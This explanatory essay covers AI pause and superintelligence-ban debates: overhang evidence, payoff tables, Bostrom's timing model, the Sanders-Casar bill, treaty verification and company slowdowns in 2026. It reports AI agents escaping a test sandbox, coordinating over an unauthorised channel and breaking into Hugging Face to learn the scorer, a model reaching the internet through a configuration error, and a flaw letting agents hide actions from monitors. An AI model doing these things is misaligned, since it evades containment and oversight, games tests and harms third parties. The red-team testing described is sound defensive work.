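History offers little support for the idea that progress fully catches up after a pause. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang, meaning rapid catching up after an outside interruption. The best match was the land speed record. It stalled in 1939 as war diverted industry, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of extremely fast progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the old trend. Fibre-optic cables fit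 the expected curve better, but their slowdown was caused by technical difficulty rather than a ban. Heninger concludes that nobody should treat overhang as the default outcome.

That seems right, but his search is weaker evidence that a narrow cap would not cause an overhang. Prohibition is the only reversed ban he discusses at length, and he could not find usable figures for the cost of producing alcohol before and after it. And the land speed record caught up because jet engines had other buyers throughout the interruption, as AI chips would during a cap on training.

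An overhang also occurs only if the restriction ends suddenly. Stein-Perlman suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or auditing training runs instead of setting a ceiling that expires. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful phase-out, especially with foreign rivals catching up. Heninger thinks politicians would rarely lift the restrictions completely, because the coalition that won the ban would still be there to defend it.

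Even a complete rebound is not obviously worse than no pause. In the calculation above, if dangerous AI would have arrived six months into a 12-month cap, the cap delays it by six months, even at *r* = 1. The cap gains no time if the AI would have arrived after the cap ended, and the worry is that researchers lose some of the time they would have spent with steadily improving models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that researchers lose time only if developers use up the overhang much faster than they would otherwise have made the same progress, perhaps in months instead of a couple of years. Belrose is much more worried by this, because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps.

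### Pausing alone and pausing together

The argument so far assumes that everyone obeys the cap. Belrose thinks a real pause would cover only some Western countries, and that other governments would use it to attract investment and get ahead. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories based abroad, perhaps working remotely, and safety would then depend on the developers who cared least about it.

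This objection and the overhang objection partly undercut each other, as Stein-Perlman noticed. The more lost progress a company can make up right after a pause, the larger the overhang but the less of its lead it loses, so both objections can hold in part but not in full. Suppose a company six months ahead of its rival is the only one to observe the 12-month cap. If *r* is 0, it loses 7.1 months and ends up about a month behind. If *r* is 0.6, it loses 2.8 months and is still about three months ahead.

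The laboratories' reluctance to slow down alone may not be a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios calls it one. The table shows made-up payoffs for one of two equally matched companies facing the same choice. Higher numbers are better.

| The company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if it thinks winning alone is worth the risk | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if it thinks winning alone is too dangerous | 2 | 1 |

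A company that thinks winning is worth the risk does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. When both companies reason this way, they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless because each company gains by breaking it.

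If both companies think that winning alone is too dangerous, pausing together is stable, since a company that resumes work while its rival stays paused sees its payoff fall from 3 to 2. Racing is also stable, because a company that pauses alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Sam Altman told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". If the heads of the other companies really agree, they still need assurance that their rivals will pause too. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, is meant to provide that assurance.

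Where companies do think winning is worth the risk, only changing the payoffs will get them to pause. A penalty of 2 for continuing reduces the second row of the table to 2 and −1, which makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. A national law can impose such a penalty on domestic companies, but foreign ones keep the original payoffs, which is why debates about a pause often turn to treaties and how to verify them.

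Belrose would oppose a worldwide pause even if it worked. In the comments she put the chance that enforcing one would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1–2%. On those estimates, a pause would create a much larger risk than the one it removed, even if it eliminated the alignment risk. Manheim replied that states had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government, and asked whether she meant a new global body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. She conceded that a treaty might be enough but thought global governance would very likely be necessary. Her estimates explain her opposition better than the overhang argument does, and someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than tyranny has no reason to share it.

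### What delay costs

A pause also postpones any benefits of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate about AI risk, tries to work out how long people should be willing to wait. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

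He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability of disaster. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

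Life expectancy is an average, though, so it can rise even when everybody would probably die. At a 96% risk of everybody dying, it would still rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's later models account for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer, which leads them to support somewhat more caution.

The choice between now and never is also artificial, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk by some percentage each year. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

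| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, it is often best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Under the assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*g* + *m*₀), where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *g* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should accept a chance of about 19% that everyone dies.

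That threshold is too high because it assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, which overstates how many would die during a short wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. With 0.8% in the formula, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%. Someone who starts at a 20% risk and expects safety work to cut it by a tenth each year should then wait around a decade, not eight months. Death rates among people alive today would rise as they aged, but not by enough over ten years to justify the 2.5% rate.

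Bostrom's more elaborate models let the pace of safety research vary. He assumes that research surges once developers have a system they could launch, removing risk at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, and then slows down. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If developers can also speed up the earlier work, they should build the system as fast as possible and hold it back for 1.3 years. This is close to Amodei's view that time is more useful when researchers have powerful models to study. But the surge is an assumption, and without it developers would have much less reason to hurry.

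He also considers tests that developers repeat as safety work proceeds. They should then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which a pause of fixed length doesn't allow. The six-month pause the 2023 letter asked for would not have allowed this adjustment, but the letter's open-ended condition would have.

The wait could be considerably longer if medicine without superintelligence cut death rates sharply. Bostrom gives an example in which a delay of 50 years becomes reasonable, though he thinks a quick improvement is unlikely because new treatments need long trials. Counting future generations could lengthen the wait even more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from that perspective if they make extinction less likely. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose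 and less time to wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs the interests of existing people. The statistician Olle Häggström, whose interests are among those weighed, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*, and fears at 58 that it may keep him from reaching 65. Another critic complained in the comments on Bostrom's paper that the calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem, but that people would still quote it in favour of speed. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the perspective all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complex view. He also warns in the paper that its results do not imply particular policies. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to pause later, and one with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military.

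Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Heninger doubts the overhang because governments seldom lift restrictions completely, but that tendency also makes a permanent ban more likely.

A short delay is easier to justify than a long one because fewer people die during it. If a one-year cap delays superintelligence by 7.1 months, and superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time, the delay leads to about 37 million deaths, or 0.45% of the people now alive. Even counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about half a percentage point.

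## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

After requesting a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban of no fixed length. Its statement, printed in full in the press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

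Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatories at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement later listed 71,390, more than twice as many as signed the institute's 2023 letter.

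The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A view is common knowledge when people know it is widespread and know that others know this too, which can make it less risky to say aloud. A short text with famous names is probably enough for that purpose. However, its conditions for lifting a ban do not specify how many dissenting scientists would break a consensus, or whether the public would show its buy-in through polls, a referendum or a vote in parliament.

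Nobody has built superintelligence, and a developer may not know which training run will produce it. A legislator who wants to ban it therefore has to forbid something measurable that comes earlier.

Other campaigners have called for different restrictions. In September 2025, a month before the statement, a group of prominent scientists and politicians used the UN General Assembly to call for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026. A red line forbids a particular use or behaviour, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission. Evaluators can test a finished model for some of these behaviours, but a company could keep building more capable systems without crossing any red line. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that campaigners asked for a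 worldwide stop to frontier AI in September 2026. That would halt the models companies are building now, whether or not they are near superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

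The 2025 statement probably did little to bring about the bill. It came eleven months earlier and called for a ban that could be lifted, whereas the bill's ban is permanent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment. The statement may still have made the idea of a ban more familiar.

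The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* was quoting a definition that required AI to exceed humans across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The change matters because existing models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

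The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six, any one of which makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors claimed in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, a capability also on the list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

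That conclusion seems right if one takes the sponsors at their word. Their summary does have the new regulator supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to make an illegal model legal. This could work for a narrow skill, but the ability to speed up AI research seems harder to remove from a model that is good at programming and mathematics.

The bill's temporary pause has a more measurable target, systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Outside researchers have estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the pause would cover models in its class, which the 2023 letter did not. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

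Two consequences of this design look unintended. A ban on fine-tuning could stop a company from fixing a fault in a model already in use, and it would hamper alignment research, which often involves retraining models. The length of the pause would also depend on how quickly a president filled the department's posts. A president could prolong the pause by leaving them empty, and even one who opposed it would have to build the department to end it.

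After the pause, companies would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this sentence to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets.

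The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early November.

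### How a treaty would be enforced

An American law would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in another country. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements, and researchers have already drafted some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

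*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further. Its first article bars member states from developing superintelligence or seeking to. They must also support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop anyone else from developing it, including in non-member states. Only members may own or run the AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The team considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty too weak a model because that treaty limits a danger that already exists, while a single breakout by anyone would defeat a ban on superintelligence. The agreement also has to stop people from building it by accident.

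Enforcing such a ban takes several measures, because each leaves a gap:

1. Compute thresholds stand in for capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists.
2. A register of chips tells inspectors where large training runs could take place. Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so counting new ones as they leave the factory is feasible.
3. Inspections check that owners use their registered chips as they have declared.
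4. Limits on research keep the thresholds meaningful. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, which is 243 times fewer.
5. Measures against violators give states a reason to comply. They could range from export controls to sabotage or air strikes, and states would certainly disagree about which of these are "reasonable".

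Inspectors' ability to detect cheating would depend mainly on the size of the training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that a run uses 40% of that capacity and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
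|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A state would struggle to hide the largest of these training runs. The site would use as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, and satellites could photograph its cooling equipment. But a run at the bill's threshold needs only as much power as some 3,000 American homes, and an ordinary data centre or a converted factory could supply it. Newer chips would make the site smaller still. A treaty with a low threshold is therefore safer in principle but harder to verify. Better algorithms make verification harder still, because they reduce the computing power that dangerous training needs and so move it towards the top of the table.

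Missile silos are much easier to monitor than AI training runs. A silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, and satellites can watch the months of digging and concrete work. A training run in a data centre that already has its chips changes nothing a satellite can see, and the same chips can serve customers the next day. The finished model is a file, so a violator could copy it to a portable drive and send it abroad, whereas someone who wants a second missile has to build one. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed in a large secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them.

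Inspectors could do a lot with existing methods, such as auditing chip factories and customs records, counting the chips at a declared site, reading its electricity meters and interviewing its staff. Nuclear inspectors do similar work when they account for uranium, which, like advanced chips, is a scarce input that few places can produce.

It is harder to establish what the chips have been computing. Inspectors could examine the code and data, but companies and armed forces guard these closely, and there is no well-tested way to prove that a chip did only permitted work without revealing the code and data. Power use is a poor guide, because much of modern training has a model produce answers for software to grade, which looks a lot like answering customers. A register would also miss chips that smugglers or earlier buyers already hold. Limits on research are probably the hardest to verify,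 since a researcher can have an important idea with only a notebook. For these limits, a treaty would have to rely largely on whistleblowers and most researchers' reluctance to break the law.

### What polls can show

The organisers of the 2025 statement support it with their own poll. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the poll found that 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo, which leaves about three in ten who gave some other answer. The organisers have an interest in a high figure, so it is worth checking exactly what position people agreed with.

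The two conditions make it easy to agree, both for people who want superintelligence banned forever and for people who look forward to it but want safety tests first. Under the second condition, developers would have to wait for the public's approval, which few members of the public would turn down. A question about the Sanders-Casar bill would have to mention a permanent ban and prison sentences, so it would probably get less support, and less still if it added that China might continue. The 64% is still decent evidence that most people do not want companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can, but it is weak evidence that they want any particular law.

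Pollsters may soon have trouble asking about superintelligence. In September 2026 Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If the new name catches on, some respondents will think a question about banning superintelligence is about ChatGPT.

Votes are also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that most voters rejected AI data centres where these were on the ballot on 3 November 2026, but that the backlash has a lot to do with electricity bills and noise.

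### Objections to a ban

Critics object that a law cannot ban something it cannot define. *Reason* points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, though Casar presents it as the bill's main target. Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries experts must interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

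Yampolskiy is right about regulation in general. A drug company does not have to work out for itself what counts as safe, because it can ask the regulator before it sells anything. His reply is weaker for a criminal offence that covers recklessness, when the law forbids any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and the department that would interpret the phrase does not yet exist. A compute threshold avoids most of this vagueness, but it includes harmless large models and excludes dangerous small ones.

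A second worry is that a ban would concentrate power. Whoever enforces it decides who may own advanced chips, and the institute's draft reserves the most important ones for member states. Nora Belrose's fear of tyranny under a worldwide pause applies even more to a permanent ban. Supporters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. The 2025 statement lists losses of freedom and civil liberties among the dangers, and Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" cannot be left to write their own rules. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, the enforcers would hold their powers for decades or longer with little benefit to the public.

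The objection about rivals probably carries the most weight in Washington, where the Trump administration sees AI as a race against China. It also troubles some people who want strict regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban". He wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors narrowed their definition, but the ban in the later text is just as permanent. The sponsors respond by combining the ban with export controls and a search for agreements abroad. They can also cite AI company leaders. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an earlier release from Sanders' office, quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as willing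 to support a slowdown if other countries joined in.

As with rival companies, much depends on whether winning alone is worth the risk. A country that bans superintelligence at home gives up little if nobody could control the technology, but risks being dominated if whoever builds it first could control it. The bill's pause is harder to defend on these grounds than its ban, because it would stop American companies from improving commercial models that nobody considers superintelligent while foreign companies continued. The pause would also postpone the benefits of AI. When a member of Congress called for the pause in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer replied that AI research might save his life.

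### How governments have responded

No national government appears to have banned superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that he supported an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he has no power to create one. In September 2026, a year after the red lines call, Trump told the General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning, so he may only have been promising to encourage AI. Either way, his statement made an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 very unlikely.

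The American government has preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

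The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November 2026 slightly improved the prospects of a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1". The existing bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto anything that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

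Casar seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. A day before he first posted the idea, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. A narrower bill would have a better chance of passing, but it would have to define when a company that uses AI to write code and run experiments has begun to let AI build its own successor, which the longer bill left undefined.

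## AI companies slowing their own work in 2026

Between August and November 2026, while the bill to ban superintelligence was in committee, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, shelved one model and postponed another. Accidents prompted most of these decisions, and each company chose for itself what to stop and when to resume.

### From a dropped pledge to the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development in early 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a shared ability to slow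 down. That fits the February change, because a company loses no ground if its rivals slow down too.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He may be wrong about the date, but the misbehaviour has already happened, so his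 scenario requires only more capable agents.

The same month, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking Washington to help prepare a slowdown. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1,134 signatories, and the count had passed 1,200 by the end of July. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 September Pachocki published an essay in which he urged "extreme caution" and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had shared safety standards. OpenAI announced the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

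Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Its title borrows the letter's phrase and its text links to the letter's website, so the letter at least gave executives a name for what they were proposing. But Amodei attributes his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and the speed-up in AI progress since the summer.

### What the companies stopped

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What continued |
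|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, outside cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks | Other training, the release of Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests with AI agents |
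| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Work on existing models |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days per model | The same research with older models |

Both August pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI, which gave the dates in *Path to Astra*, paused in response to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and was responding to break-ins by its own models at three organisations during badly configured tests. Neither company seems to have let outsiders check that the work had stopped. The pauses did little to delay products.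 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pause, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, six days after restarting its largest run.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 23 October OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. That wording suggests that customers could use the released models throughout the pause.

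OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring before it restarted. This work is better evidence for short pauses than any argument about what researchers might do with the time, although a company could presumably run the same tests without stopping its training.

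Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's word that the repairs were made. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

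A week into the pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on safety tests and did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The decision kept a risky model from the public and also made business sense, since few companies want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as four layers of oversight built on self-regulation and mentions no limit on training. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The accord came too late to have caused the August and September pauses, and OpenAI resumed training two days after signing it.

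### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced another slowdown at the company, a delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. According to the central passage, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic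 would wait longer if necessary.

This is close to the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, which would have required a stop until safeguards were good enough. But in this case Anthropic set the standard itself, shortly before applying it, and can lower it again.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to keep some distance from full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He called the wait an experiment and a "first small step". The law he proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

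Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic loses control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would give humanity only 84 more days.

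Even 84 days overstates the delay, because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, they do seven days' worth of work in each 14-day wait and lose the other seven. Over six generations, they lose 42 days. If each new model makes research only 20% faster, they lose 14 days in total. The longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay progress more, but still by only 180 to 270 days in total if research speed doubled with each generation.

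The wait could also give evaluators time to test a model before it works on its successor, though two weeks is short for that too. The promised wait begins when training ends, so it may not cover unfinished versions of the same model.

The more a company's progress comes from AI doing research, the more such a wait would slow it. Amodei thinks this automation is the main reason for the recent speed-up. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If he is right, a waiting period would not affect the main cause of OpenAI's acceleration, at least for now. But he expects AI to help find improvements to pretraining as early as 2027.

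### OpenAI's proposed limit

In an essay published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Sam Altman endorsed the essay as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

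Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss (if the logarithms are natural). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

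On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (a perplexity of 2.5). Pachocki suspects that new capabilities may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know which ones. Exame stresses that this range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki does not propose it as the limit.

Developers can measure perplexity continuously during pretraining, so they could see a limit approaching. Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability, because a better algorithm gets more capability from the same compute. But laboratories train on different data, and perplexity figures from different test texts are not comparable. Improvements after pretraining can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. This is a serious gap, because both August pauses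 concerned training done after pretraining. A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse at predicting text, which is much easier than making them better. Pachocki recognises some of these problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. Researchers now do this partly by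 reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives a replacement for this monitoring as an example of a milestone.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) similarly criticizes Pachocki's essay and notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to agree. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards that companies promised under the White House accord, but those standards are voluntary too.

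OpenAI did not stop any work when it made the proposal, but it published its perplexity scores over time, which it considers competitively sensitive. Other companies could do the same without any agreement, and that would be an easy way to test whether they are interested in the proposal.

### What the slowdowns cost

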